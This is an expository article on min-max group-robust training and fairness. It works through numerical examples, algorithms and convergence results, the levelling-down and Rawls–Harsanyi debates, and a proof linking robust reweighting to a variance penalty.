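# Min-max training and fairness across groups: the variance argument and the evidence

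## Average loss, largest loss and how a model is trained on either

Training adjusts a machine-learning model's internal numbers, called parameters, until its predictions fit the training examples well. The usual measure of fit is a loss, a number that is higher when the predictions are worse. Most training looks for the model with the lowest mean loss over all the training data. Textbooks call this empirical risk minimisation (ERM), and a plainer name is average-loss training.

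A model with a low average loss can still have a high loss on part of the data, especially a small part. If the data fall into groups, a developer can instead measure the loss on each group separately and look for the model whose largest group loss is as small as possible. This is min-max training, also called minimax, agnostic or group distributionally robust training. Mohri, Sivek and Suresh (2019), in *Agnostic Federated Learning*, based a notion of fairness on it, called good-intent fairness. Collins, Mokhtari and Shakkottai (2020), in *Task-Robust Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning*, wrote that it also implicitly regularises the variance of the losses, and so encourages a model that performs similarly on every task. Because this claim goes beyond the largest loss, judging it requires distinguishing between the worst-group loss (the largest of the group losses), the spread (how far apart the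 group losses are) and the average.

### Groups, tasks and clients

A group is any subset of people or data on which the loss is measured separately. Mohri and colleagues started from federated learning, in which a central server trains one model on data that stay on many phones or other devices, called clients. Their groups are clients or clusters of clients and, later in the paper, the values of a protected attribute such as race or gender. For Collins and colleagues, the groups are tasks, each a family of small learning problems that the model must learn from a few examples. *Optimal Multi-Distribution Learning* (Zhang, Zhan and colleagues, 2023) covers both federated clients and demographic subpopulations with a single framework, in which one shared model should have a low loss on the worst of k data sources. The formula requires only one loss per group, whatever the groups are.

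The real goal is often accuracy, the share of correct answers. In *Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization*, Cairney-Leeming, Sanyal and Lampert (2026) define fairness as the highest possible accuracy on the worst group. They train on a continuous loss instead, because accuracy changes in jumps as the parameters change and so gives training no slope to follow.

Write L₁, …, Lₖ for the losses of one model on k groups, and p₁, …, pₖ for the groups' shares of the data. The two kinds of training then differ in one place:

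- average-loss training minimises p₁L₁ + … + pₖLₖ;
- min-max training minimises the largest of L₁, …, Lₖ.

Average-loss training gives each group influence in proportion to its size. The largest loss doesn't depend on group size, so a group of fifty people can determine it as easily as a group of fifty thousand.

### An example with two groups

Mohri and colleagues use a small example to prove that minimizing the average loss and minimizing the largest group loss can produce different models, even with unlimited data. The model receives the same input for every person, so it can only output a single number q, its probability that the label is 1. There are two groups of equal size. In group 1 the label is always 1, and in group 2 the labels 0 and 1 occur equally often. The loss is the cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the label that occurred.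 The loss is 0 if that probability is 1 and 0.693 if it is 1/2, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

Group 1 therefore has the loss −ln q, and group 2 has −½ ln q − ½ ln(1 − q). The average of the two is lowest at q = 3/4, the share of 1s in the pooled data. At that value, group 1 has a loss of 0.288 and group 2 has a loss of 0.837.

The min-max solution is the value of q that makes the larger of the two groups' losses as small as possible. Group 2 has the larger loss when q is above 1/2, and that loss falls as q decreases toward 1/2. Below 1/2, group 1 has the larger loss, which rises as q decreases further. The larger loss is therefore smallest at q = 1/2, where both groups have a loss of 0.693. The table also includes an intermediate model at q = 0.6.

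| q | Group 1 loss | Group 2 loss | Worst-group loss | Gap | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 (average-loss training) | 0.288 | 0.837 | 0.837 | 0.549 | 0.562 |
| 0.60 | 0.511 | 0.714 | 0.714 | 0.203 | 0.612 |
| 0.50 (min-max training) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |

From the first row to the last, the gap vanishes. Group 2's loss falls by 0.144, group 1's rises by 0.405, and the average rises from 0.562 to 0.693. Nearly three quarters of the reduction in the gap therefore comes from group 1 getting worse. Someone who looked only at the gap would call this a complete success and miss the increase in average loss. The worst-group loss, which min-max training minimises, does improve, but only by 0.144.

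The middle row shows that the worst-group loss and the spread can change by very different amounts. Moving q from 0.75 to 0.6 lowers group 2's loss by 0.123, most of the total reduction of 0.144. Moving q from 0.6 to 0.5 lowers the worst-group loss by only 0.020 more, but it closes a gap of 0.203, almost entirely by raising group 1's loss. The min-max formula does not include the gap. In this example, 0.693 is the lowest loss that any q can give group 2, and group 1 has the same loss at that q only because of the numbers chosen.

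The result of average-loss training also depends on group sizes. If group 1 supplied nine tenths of the data, average-loss training would choose q = 0.95, and group 2's loss would rise to 1.52. Min-max training would still choose q = 1/2. Avoiding this dependence on group size was much of the original motive for min-max training in federated learning, where a phone's share of the training data depends on accidents such as whether it is charging or connected. Mohri and colleagues saw no reason for a model to favor some users because of such accidents.

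The example also shows that equalizing loss across clients need not equalize it across demographic groups. Suppose two hospitals train a model together, and each hospital's patients are half from group 1 and half from group 2. At q = 3/4 both hospitals have a loss of 0.562, the lowest either can have, so min-max training over hospitals stops there, even though the gap between the groups is still 0.549. Papadaki, Martinez and colleagues (2022), in *Minimax Demographic Group Fairness in Federated Learning*, show that the min-max solution for clients is also one for groups if some mixture of the clients reproduces the group weights that the group-level solution requires. This condition holds, for example, if every group has a client made up entirely of its members. The two hospitals cannot meet it here, because their patient mixes are identical and reweighting the hospitals shifts no weight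 from one group to the other.

### The worst group and the worst mixture

Those group weights come from a second way of writing the min-max objective, and nearly all the algorithms use it. Give each group a weight w₁, …, wₖ, none of them negative and all summing to one. Mathematicians call the set of all such weightings the simplex. With two groups it is a line segment, with three a triangle, and each corner puts the whole weight on one group. Now take the worst case over every weighting instead of over every group:

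minimise, over models, the maximum over weightings of w₁L₁ + … + wₖLₖ.

The largest weighted average of the group losses equals the largest group loss, because a weighted average cannot exceed the largest of its numbers and reaches it when that number has all the weight. In the example, at q = 3/4, equal weights give 0.562, weights of 0.2 and 0.8 give 0.727, and putting all the weight on group 2 gives 0.837, the worst-group loss. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) make the same point in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, noting that the weighted sum is linear in the weights and that a linear function over a simplex reaches its maximum at a corner.

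The rewriting also gives a bound on the trained model's loss. A model with a worst-group loss of 0.693 has an expected loss of at most 0.693 on any population that mixes the same groups, whatever the proportions. The literature calls the model robust in this sense. The rewriting also helps with training because the group weights can change gradually, whereas the identity of the worst group changes abruptly.

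### The training loop

The standard algorithm alternates between updating the model and updating the weights. It starts with weights that are equal or that match the groups' shares of the data. It computes the slope of the weighted loss with respect to the parameters and moves the parameters a small step downhill. It then measures the group losses under the current model and shifts weight towards the groups with high loss. It repeats both steps thousands of times or more. The procedure is called gradient descent-ascent because the parameters move down the slope of the weighted loss and the weights move up it.

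The published versions differ mainly in how they update the weights. Mohri and colleagues add a small multiple of each group's estimated loss to its weight, then replace the results with the nearest set of non-negative weights that sum to one. Sagawa and colleagues multiply each weight by the exponential of a small multiple of the group's loss, then divide by the total. They report that a pass over the data takes within 5% of the time it takes in ordinary training.

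*Minimax Group Fairness* (Diana, Gill and colleagues, 2021) uses the exponential rule in an algorithm called MinimaxFair. In every round, the learner finds the best model for the current weights instead of taking a small step. In the running example, if group 1 has weight w, the weighted loss is lowest at q = (1 + w)/2. Starting with w = 1/2 gives q = 0.75 and losses of 0.288 for group 1 and 0.837 for group 2. With a step size of 1, the exponentials are 1.333 and 2.309, and dividing these by their total gives the new weights, 0.366 and 0.634. The next three models have q = 0.683, 0.641 and 0.614. Over further rounds, the weight on group 1 falls towards zero and q approaches 1/2.

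A more direct method, which finds the worst group at each step and trains on that group alone, tends to be unstable. *The Simulacrum* (2026), a paper on training forecasting models, attributes this to only one data source contributing a gradient to each update. It replaces the maximum with a smooth function that exceeds it by at most (ln k)/ψ, where the developer can raise ψ during training. Sagawa and colleagues also saw instability in an earlier algorithm that picked the worst group at each iteration, and they attribute their own algorithm's stability to its gradual updates.

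Gradual updates don't always stop the weights from collapsing onto one group, though. Ramesh, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Task GRPO*, ran a loop of this kind on language models with reasoning tasks as the groups. They maximised the lowest reward, which is the same objective with the sign reversed. The weights soon collapsed onto whichever task was worst at the time and jumped when another task became the worst. A planning puzzle called Countdown got almost no weight after the early steps. The collapse is consistent with the mathematics, since for any fixed model the worst weighting puts all the weight on the worst task.

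In some cases, ordinary training with the right fixed weights gives the min-max model. In the running example, those weights are all on group 2. Sagawa and colleagues prove that such weights always exist when the losses are convex (roughly bowl-shaped as functions of the parameters) and the set of allowed models is convex and bounded. But the weights depend on the solution, so finding them is no easier than solving the min-max problem. Without convexity, they may not exist. In a counterexample with two data points, the min-max model has a worst loss of 0.6, while every fixed weighting leads to a model with a worst loss of 1.0.

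### What the convergence proofs cover

Convexity is just as important for the training loop. The proofs treat training as a game in which a learner chooses the model to lower the weighted loss and an adversary chooses the weights to raise it. For convex losses with bounded slopes and a bounded set of parameters, Mohri and colleagues prove that after T steps the worst-group loss on the training data exceeds the best achievable value by at most a constant divided by √T, in expectation. Making this bound ten times smaller therefore takes a hundred times as many steps. The guarantee applies to the parameters averaged over all steps, not to the final model.

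The constant depends on the number of groups, k. In the bound of Sagawa and colleagues, the error grows roughly in proportion to k. Soma, Gatmiry and Jegelka (2022) reduce this to roughly √k in *Optimal algorithms for group distributionally robust optimization and beyond*, and prove that no algorithm can improve on that by more than a constant factor.

Diana and colleagues prove that, with k groups and losses between 0 and 1, MinimaxFair needs at most (ln k)/(2ε²) rounds to come within ε of the lowest possible worst-group loss. With ten groups and ε = 0.01, that is about 11,500 rounds, each of which requires an exact solution of the weighted problem. This is possible for least-squares regression, but no efficient exact method exists for minimising the number of classification errors, so they use heuristics for that case.

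MinimaxFair returns a randomised model, which picks one of the models from all the rounds at random, and its guarantee concerns the expected loss over that draw. Zhang and colleagues show that insisting on a single model can require more data. Let d be the VC dimension of the class of allowed models, a measure of its richness. Up to logarithmic factors, a randomised model needs about (d + k)/ε² examples in total, whereas a single model from the class needs on the order of dk/ε² in some hard cases. With d = 100 and k = 10, these come to roughly 110/ε² and 1,000/ε² examples.

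The theoretical guarantees are much weaker for neural networks, whose training loss is not convex. Collins and colleagues prove that their version of the loop reaches a point where the slope with respect to the parameters is nearly zero and the weights are nearly the worst possible for that model. Such a point may be far from the min-max solution, and the bound on the computation needed to reach it grows as the fifth power of the precision, compared with the square in the convex case. *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron* (2026) still describes the nonconvex problem as challenging, even though its model is a single neuron. Mohri and colleagues and Sagawa and colleagues nevertheless ran their algorithms on nonconvex models, so the case for min-max training of neural networks depends on experiments.

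## Good-intent fairness: what it promises and what it leaves out

Calling a min-max model fair would take a further argument, even if training reached that model exactly. Mohri and colleagues begin their argument by distinguishing bias in the training data from bias in the training procedure. They illustrate the first with a model that predicts a person's salary from education, location, age and gender. If the women in the data consistently earned less than the men, whatever their education, the data already contain the discrimination. They illustrate the second with an image-recognition model whose training relied heavily on pictures of people of certain races, so that it fits those races too closely and the others badly.

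Formally, an algorithm has good-intent fairness if it seeks the min-max model for groups of people who share a value of a protected attribute. This definition concerns only the algorithm's objective, and does not limit any group's loss or the gaps between groups' losses.

Some descriptions of good-intent fairness go further than its definition, which does not require losses to be similar or equal. Mohri and colleagues write in their introduction that the resulting model treats all protected categories similarly. *Fairness and Privacy in Federated Learning and Their Implications in Healthcare* (Annapareddy, Preston and Fox, 2023) describes one version of good intent as minimising the losses of all clients "equally".

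The two kinds of bias are also harder to separate than they seem, since a shortage of pictures of some races is itself a fact about the data. It may be more exact to say that min-max training changes how much each group counts and treats every label as correct. Giving a group more weight also has limits, because it doesn't add pictures. Diana and colleagues prove that a group's error on new data differs from its error on the training data by at most roughly a constant divided by √n, where n is the number of training examples from that group. By this bound, a group with 100 pictures has a margin of error about ten times as wide as a group with 10,000. If the small group also has the highest error, min-max training depends mostly on the less reliable error estimate. This probably helps explain why, according to Annapareddy and colleagues, agnostic models work best in small federated networks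 and generalise poorly with large numbers of clients.

### Low loss on discriminatory labels

Mohri and colleagues state that their approach "does not reduce bias in the training data". Invented numbers for the salary example show how much this leaves out. Suppose the men and women in the data have the same qualifications, but employers paid the men 50,000 and the women 40,000. The loss is squared error, with salaries in thousands.

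| Model | Prediction for men | Prediction for women | Loss for men | Loss for women | Worst-group loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses gender | 50 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ignores gender | 45 | 45 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Predicts the men's salary for everyone | 50 | 50 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

Min-max training picks the model in the first row. That model has the lowest possible loss for each group and no gap between them, but anyone who used it to set salaries would pay women a fifth less than equally qualified men. The model that removes the discrimination has the highest worst-group loss in the table, because the loss measures agreement with what employers paid.

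In *Minimax Pareto Fairness*, Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro (2020) make this limit explicit by considering only problems in which discrimination has not affected the labels. They also prove that, with unlimited data and no restriction on the model, the conflict between groups fades as the input features identify a person's group more exactly, because the model can then give each group its own best prediction. This is desirable when the labels are accurate, but with the salary data the model would reproduce each group's past treatment more closely.

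The choice of loss can also make the criterion meaningless. Diana and colleagues point out that a classifier that never predicts a positive has a false positive rate of zero for every group. Such a classifier is useless, but it is min-max optimal for false positives and has no spread across groups.

### Ties at the maximum

Mohri and colleagues also claim, in effect, that min-max training makes the other groups worse off only where this helps the worst-off group. This is not true of every min-max solution. Suppose one model has losses of 0.30 and 0.10 on two groups, and another has losses of 0.30 and 0.25. If no model has a maximum loss below 0.30, both are min-max solutions, but the second model's extra loss of 0.15 on the second group does not help the first group.

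The running example has no such tie, because only q = 1/2 gives the lowest maximum. A tie appears if we add a third group whose label is always 1 and whose members the model can recognise from the input. The model can then give this group a separate probability r, with a loss of −ln r. The lowest possible worst-group loss is still 0.693, since group 2 can do no better, and any r from 1/2 to 1 keeps the third group's loss at or below that level. A min-max solution may therefore leave the third group with a loss of 0.693, even though r = 1 would reduce it to zero without raising any other group's loss.

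The obvious repair is to choose the min-max solution with the lowest average loss. Diana and colleagues do this with a second algorithm, MinimaxFairRelaxed, which looks for the lowest average loss among models whose group losses are all at or below a bound γ. With γ set to the min-max value, it picks the model with group losses of 0.30 and 0.10 over the one with 0.30 and 0.25. A developer can also loosen the bound. In the two-group running example, raising γ from 0.693 to 0.714 allows q = 0.6 and lowers the average loss from 0.693 to 0.612.

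The algorithm gives each group a weight equal to its share of the data plus a penalty. The penalty rises while the group's loss is above γ and falls while the loss is below it, but never drops below zero, so a group's weight is always at least its share of the data. The proven guarantee is far weaker than MinimaxFair's. For ten groups and a precision of 0.01, it requires about 250 billion rounds, compared with about 11,500 for MinimaxFair.

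Martinez and colleagues instead restrict the choice to Pareto-efficient models. A model is Pareto-efficient if no other allowed model is at least as good for every group and better for at least one. They call this "no unnecessary harm", and it rules out the model with losses of 0.30 and 0.25. Weak Pareto optimality, a weaker condition, doesn't rule it out. *Scalable Min-Max Optimization via Primal-Dual Exact Pareto Optimization* (2025) defines a model as weakly Pareto optimal if no other model lowers all the losses at once. Both models in the pair meet this condition because no model lowers the 0.30.

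Martinez and colleagues also note that minimising a weighted sum of the losses gives an efficient model whenever every weight is above zero, so the model can be inefficient only if some weight is zero. MinimaxFair's exponential rule only brings weights close to zero, but the projection step of Mohri and colleagues can set a group's weight to exactly zero, and that group then has no effect on the next update of the model.

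### Lexicographic fairness

With three or more groups, efficient models can still tie on worst-group loss. For example, one model might have losses of 0.30, 0.28 and 0.02, and another 0.30, 0.20 and 0.20. Neither is better for every group. If the groups are equally large, choosing the lowest average loss favours the first model, which has a lower loss for the third group but a higher one for the second. If the groups differ in size, the average gives larger groups more weight, so the choice between tied models brings back the dependence on group size that min-max training removed.

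Diana, Gill and colleagues (2021), in *Lexicographically Fair Learning*, extend concern for the worst-off group to the other groups. Their rule minimises the highest group loss, then the second-highest among the models that achieve this, then the third-highest, and so on. In the example it chooses losses of 0.30, 0.20 and 0.20. The philosopher John Rawls described the same procedure for the welfare of social positions in *A Theory of Justice* (1999, first published in 1971) and called it the lexical difference principle. He thought it would rarely matter in practice, because where the better-off stand to gain a lot, there will surely be some way to improve the position of the worse-off as well. A society can do this through taxes and transfers, but a trained model cannot pass the accuracy it gains on one group to another, so there is less reason to expect ties on the highest group loss to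 be rare.

Lexicographic fairness is very sensitive to small errors. In an example from the paper, a learner can use either of two classifiers or choose between them at random. In the table, the paper's small margin is 0.001.

| Model | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 |
| Classifier B | 0.502 | 0 | 0.500 |
| A or B with equal probability | 0.501 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

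The lowest possible maximum is 0.500, and only classifier A achieves it, so A is also the exact lexicographic solution. But a developer estimating this maximum from a finite sample might get 0.501. The equal mixture then becomes admissible, and the procedure chooses it because its second-highest loss is 0.250 instead of 0.500. The 0.001 error therefore changes two groups' losses by 0.250 each, including group 3's, which rises from 0.

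Diana and colleagues therefore reject the natural definition of approximate fairness, which requires only that each sorted loss be close to its exact lexicographic value. Their definition carries the error allowed at each stage into the next, so they compare the second-highest loss with what is achievable when the highest loss is only approximately minimal. They prove that, with enough examples from every group, a model that meets this definition on the training data also approximately meets it on the population.

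Limiting the second-highest loss is also computationally difficult because the limit is not convex. For example, models with group losses of (0.4, 0) and (0, 0.4) both have a second-highest loss of zero, but an equal mixture of them has a second-highest loss of 0.2. The paper instead limits the total loss of every possible set of groups, and these limits are convex. With 20 groups there are about a million such sets, so rather than check each one, the algorithm searches directly for the limit that the current model exceeds the most.

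### The argument against equal losses

A more familiar approach to group fairness requires all groups to have the same loss or error rate. Diana and colleagues argue that min-max training is preferable. Suppose some allowed model gives every group the same loss g. A min-max solution makes the largest group loss as small as possible, so no group's loss exceeds g. Every group is therefore at least as well off as in the equal-loss model.

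The argument needs no convexity, and it holds even for a min-max solution that breaks ties badly. If the min-max losses are 0.30 and 0.10, an equal-loss model can achieve at best 0.30 for both groups. One could produce such a model by deliberately making the min-max model worse for the better-off group, and Diana and colleagues present this procedure to show what is wrong with equal losses. Martinez and colleagues prove a matching result but draw a milder conclusion. They leave the decision to policymakers and, if a policy demands equality, would start from the min-max model and degrade it.

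The argument applies only to exact equality. A model that narrows the gap without closing it can be better for some groups than the min-max solution. Suppose the min-max losses on three groups are 0.30, 0.10 and 0.28, and another efficient model has losses of 0.32, 0.20 and 0.21. The gap between the highest and lowest loss falls from 0.20 to 0.12, and the third group gains, but the worst-group loss rises. Martinez and colleagues mention this possibility and note that it can only occur with more than two groups. With two groups, the efficient model with the smallest gap also has the lowest worst-group loss. This gives the variance claim some support for two groups, though only among efficient models.

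### Levelling down

Philosophers objected to strict equality on similar grounds long before anyone applied it to error rates. The levelling-down objection is that, if equality is all that matters, a state in which everyone is equally badly off is better than one in which some people are better off and nobody is worse off. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) apply this objection to fairness methods in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*. One of their legal examples is Jackson, Mississippi, which closed its public swimming pools after an order to desegregate them. The US Supreme Court upheld the closure in 1971.

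They use "levelling down" to mean harming a better-off group without helping a worse-off one. For example, raising one group's loss from 0.10 to 0.30 to match another group's unchanged loss of 0.30 is levelling down. Min-max training does not level down in the running example, even though most of the narrowing comes from group 1's higher loss, because both groups share one q and group 2 can gain only if group 1 loses.

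It is harder to establish how often fairness methods do this. Mittelstadt and colleagues cite a study by Zietlow and colleagues, in which most fairness methods for computer vision narrowed the gap in recall, the share of true cases a model finds, by lowering average recall for every group. When Mittelstadt and colleagues ran Fairlearn, a widely used fairness toolkit, on a standard data set for predicting income, the gap closed partly because one group improved and partly because the other got worse. They could not tell from those runs whether the deterioration was necessary. The usual practice of reporting only the difference between two groups' figures hides any such deterioration.

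Their alternative is to require a minimum performance for every group. When they applied this to the rate of positive decisions on the same income data, the disadvantaged group's rate rose until it met the other group's, and then both rose together, with a growing loss of accuracy. These results come from the training data, so they illustrate the mechanism better than they predict performance on new people. The constraint has the same form as the bound γ in MinimaxFairRelaxed, except that it sets a minimum on performance instead of a maximum on loss.

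### Reasons to care about the gap

Strict egalitarians hold that inequality is bad even when it has no bad effects. Few philosophers value only equality, but a pluralist can count it as one good among several and accept some loss of welfare for it. Others care about gaps because they affect how people relate to one another. Mittelstadt and colleagues list as effects servility and a lack of self-respect in the worst-off, and arrogance in the better-off. A face-recognition gate that nearly always works for one group and often fails for another could plausibly have such effects even if nobody knew how to lower the higher error rate.

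Competition gives a more concrete reason. Suppose a screening model shortlists 90 of 100 qualified applicants from group A and 70 of 100 from group B, and an employer fills 80 jobs by drawing at random from the shortlist. On average, group A gets 45 jobs and group B gets 35. If the model gets worse for group A and shortlists only 70 of its qualified applicants, each group gets 40. This is levelling down when measured by loss, but it transfers an average of five jobs from group A to group B, whose error rate hasn't changed. The argument that the min-max solution is at least as good for every group therefore doesn't settle the matter, because it compares losses, and loss is a poor measure here of how well off a group is.

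Mittelstadt and colleagues accept this kind of justification for scarce goods but think it seldom fits machine learning, since most classifiers do not hand out a fixed number of places. In cancer screening, missing more tumours in men does not help find any in women. They also allow for levelling down as a protest. When opponents sued to block same-sex marriage in Benton County, Oregon, the county stopped issuing all marriage licences until the courts had settled the question. A developer could likewise hold back a model's performance for a company's most valuable customers until the model worked for everyone. Both cases depend on a purpose beyond equalising rates, and Mittelstadt and colleagues find that developers who impose equal rates hardly ever state one.

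### Rawls, Harsanyi and the price of the worst group

A different objection is that min-max training gives too much weight to the worst-off group. The philosophical model for min-max training is Rawls's difference principle, which permits social and economic inequalities only if they bring the greatest expected benefit to the least advantaged. *Rawlsian Fair Adaptation of Deep Learning Classifiers* (2021) calls the model with the lowest maximum error rate the "Rawls classifier". Both approaches also disregard the size of the gaps between groups. Rawls writes that one needs to identify the least advantaged position, and that how far it lies below the others does not matter.

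The economist John Harsanyi (1975) attacked the principle soon after the book appeared, arguing in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* that maximin, the rule of making the worst outcome as good as possible, leads to absurd decisions. In one of his examples, a doctor has enough antibiotic for only one of two pneumonia patients. One is otherwise healthy, and the other has terminal cancer and would gain a few months. In another, a society can spend its surplus either on advanced mathematics for a person with exceptional talent or on training that would bring a trivial improvement to a person with a severe intellectual disability. Harsanyi says the difference principle favours the person who gains less in both cases. His more serious objection is that it gives the worst-off person's slightest interest priority over everyone else's most important interests.

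Min-max training compares outcomes after the choice, so the pneumonia case is a weaker objection to it than it seems. If outcomes are measured by the life each patient has left, the worst outcome is the same whichever patient goes without the drug, and a lexicographic comparison breaks the tie in favor of patient A. A tie-break doesn't help in the education case, because the same person is worst off however the money is spent.

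Min-max training makes this kind of trade. In the running example, moving from q = 0.6 to q = 0.5 raises group 1's loss about nine times as much as it lowers group 2's. With a hundred groups, the objective would improve even if lowering the highest loss by 0.001 raised the other 99 by 0.2 each. The other groups' only protection is that none of their losses can end up above the old worst-group loss.

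Rawls had two replies, and neither helps min-max training much. Rawls (1974), in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, separated maximin as a standard of distributive equity from maximin as a rule for choice under uncertainty, and said his reasons for the standard did not depend on the rule. This answers the charge that he had assumed extreme caution, but it does not answer the education example, which is about distribution. He also called maximin "a macro not a micro principle", meant for a society's institutions and not for a doctor's treatment of patients. Harsanyi answered that the examples apply at any scale, because a health service must also decide whether to favour the patients who would benefit most or the most hopelessly ill, and that choice affects hundreds of thousands of people.

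The reply about scope may do more damage to the use of Rawls in machine learning than to Harsanyi. *Developing a Philosophical Framework for Fair Machine Learning* (2022) treats it as an open question whether principles for the basic structure of society can justify a fairness metric for a single system. Rawls's later defence of the difference principle makes the transfer harder still. Otsuka (2025) explains in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle* that this defence appeals to reciprocity and measures each person's gain relative to an equal division of income and wealth. Unlike clients who pool their data to train a shared model, people scored by a bank's credit model usually aren't in anything like a cooperative venture.

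Harsanyi proposed that people who don't know their place in society should assume an equal chance of being anyone, and so choose the arrangement with the highest average utility. If loss stands in for lost utility, that is average-loss training with every person counted once. Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, argues that the disagreement is not a technical one about decision theory but comes from different moral ideals, with Rawls modelling autonomy and reciprocity and Harsanyi impersonality. On that view, no theorem about training can settle it. A developer can still decide how much to give up for the last small gain to the worst group, and the bound γ makes that tradeoff visible.

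## The theorem behind the variance claim

Collins and colleagues claim in a single sentence that min-max training implicitly regularises the variance, meaning that it acts like adding a variance penalty to the training objective. They cite a 2016 paper for this instead of proving it. That paper links a worst case to a variance, but the variance is across the losses on individual examples, and the worst case is much less extreme than the largest loss.

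### The citation trail

The cited paper is *Statistics of Robust Optimization* (Duchi, Glynn and Namkoong, 2016). It is easy to confuse with *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives* (Duchi and Namkoong, 2016), which contains a more detailed version of the result.

Duchi and colleagues wanted a confidence interval for the lowest expected loss that any allowed model can achieve, based on a sample of n examples. For each model, they take the highest weighted average loss over all reweightings of the sample within a small distance of equal weights. They prove that, for large samples, this maximum is close to the mean loss plus √(ρ × variance / n), where ρ sets the permitted distance. For a 95% interval they use ρ = 3.84, whose square root is 1.96, so the maximum is about 1.96 standard errors above the mean, the usual textbook upper limit.

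In this result, the permitted distance from equal weights shrinks as the sample grows, while Collins and colleagues allow every weighting of a fixed set of tasks. A NeurIPS reviewer of their paper raised the related objection that the earlier work it cited on maximum losses concerned samples from a single distribution.

Gu, Lu and colleagues (2022) use the claim for a different purpose in *Min-Max Multi-objective Bilevel Optimization with Applications in Robust Machine Learning*. They write that a min-max loss improves generalisation (performance on new data) "due to variance regularization", citing Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler (2016) and Duchi and Namkoong (2018). The 2018 paper is most likely *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, whose abstract doesn't mention variance. Its method is meant to perform well on hidden subpopulations and when the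 data change. That goal is closer to fairness than a confidence interval is, but according to the abstract, this robustness sometimes slows learning.

### A penalty meant to lower test loss

Duchi and Namkoong penalised variance in *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives* for a statistical reason. A developer wants a low expected loss on new data but can only measure the mean loss on n training examples. If a model's losses vary a lot from one example to the next, that mean is an unreliable estimate. For example, two models might both have a mean loss of 0.30 on 100 examples, with standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.5. The standard errors are 0.01 and 0.05, so the second model's result could more easily be luck.

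Known bounds express the same idea. With high probability, and for all allowed models at once,

expected loss ≤ mean training loss + C₁√(variance / n) + C₂ / n,

where C₁ and C₂ are constants. It therefore seems natural to minimise the mean plus a multiple of √(variance / n), as Maurer and Pontil had proposed. But this objective is generally not convex, even if the loss on every example is.

A small example shows why. Take the numbers −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and let the loss on each be its distance from a guess θ. Each loss is convex in θ. The standard deviation of the five losses is 0.75 at θ = 0, falls to 0.71 at θ = 0.25 and θ = −0.25, and rises to 1.41 at θ = 2. Beyond that it stays at 1.41, because increasing θ further raises all five losses equally. An algorithm that only moves downhill can get stuck on this flat stretch.

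Duchi and Namkoong replace the penalty with a worst case over reweightings of the training examples. A weighted average of convex losses with nonnegative weights is convex, and so is the maximum of any collection of convex functions. Their objective is therefore convex whenever the losses are, and they show that it nearly equals the mean loss plus the variance penalty. Training resembles the loop that alternates between model and weights, except that each example has its own weight and the algorithm solves for the worst-case weights at each step.

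### The proof

Let z₁, …, zₙ be one model's losses on n training examples, with mean z̄ and variance s². Give the examples non-negative weights p₁, …, pₙ that sum to one. The chi-squared ball of radius ρ/n contains all the weightings for which

½[(np₁ − 1)² + … + (npₙ − 1)²] ≤ ρ.

At ρ = 0 the ball contains only equal weights, and it grows with ρ. The robust loss is the highest weighted average of the losses that any weights in the ball give.

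Write each weight as pᵢ = 1/n + uᵢ, so that uᵢ is the change from equal weights. The changes sum to zero, and the condition above becomes u₁² + … + uₙ² ≤ 2ρ/n². The weighted average is the mean plus the sum of the products uᵢzᵢ. Because the changes sum to zero, subtracting the mean from every loss leaves this sum unaffected:

p₁z₁ + … + pₙzₙ = z̄ + u₁(z₁ − z̄) + … + uₙ(zₙ − z̄).

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits how large such a sum of products can be. It is at most the length of the list of changes times the length of the list of deviations, where a list's length is the square root of its sum of squares. The changes have a length of at most √(2ρ)/n, and the deviations have a length of √(ns²). Multiplying these gives √(2ρs²/n). The sum reaches this limit when each change is proportional to the corresponding deviation, provided no weight becomes negative. In that case,

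robust loss = z̄ + √(2ρs²/n).

Duchi and colleagues have no factor of 2 in their version because they scale the distance differently.

For example, let ρ = 0.5 and consider four losses of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6. Their mean is 0.30 and their variance is 0.035.

| Loss | Deviation from the mean | Worst weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.2 | 0.116 |
| 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.183 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.250 |
| 0.6 | +0.3 | 0.450 |

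The penalty is √(2 × 0.5 × 0.035 / 4) = 0.094, so the robust loss is 0.394. Averaging the losses with the weights in the table gives the same number. A model with a loss of 0.35 on all four examples has a higher mean loss but a lower robust loss, 0.35, so training on the robust loss would select it.

### When the formula is exact

The formula is exact as long as the worst-case weight on the lowest loss is not negative, which holds when that loss is at most √(n/(2ρ)) standard deviations below the mean. In the example it is 1.07 standard deviations below, and the limit is 2. If ρ rises to 1.75, the limit falls to 1.07, the weight on the lowest loss reaches zero, and the robust loss is 0.475. At ρ = 3 the formula would assign that loss a weight of −0.077 and give 0.529, while the true robust loss is 0.526.

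In any list of n numbers, the lowest is at most √(n − 1) standard deviations below the mean. The formula is therefore exact for every set of losses if ρ is 0.5 or less. For larger ρ, a few unusually low losses can make it inexact.

Theorem 1 of Duchi and Namkoong covers both cases. If all possible losses lie within a range of width M, then

max(0, √(2ρs²/n) − 2Mρ/n) ≤ robust loss − z̄ ≤ √(2ρs²/n).

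The upper bound is the Cauchy–Schwarz step and always holds. The lower bound is above zero only if the variance exceeds 2ρM²/n, and the proof shows that the formula is exact in that case. When the variance is smaller, the lower bound limits the error, since it implies that the formula is too high by at most 2Mρ/n. With 10,000 examples, losses between 0 and 1, and ρ = 5, this limit is 0.001. If the standard deviation of the losses is 0.2, the formula is exact and the penalty is 0.0063.

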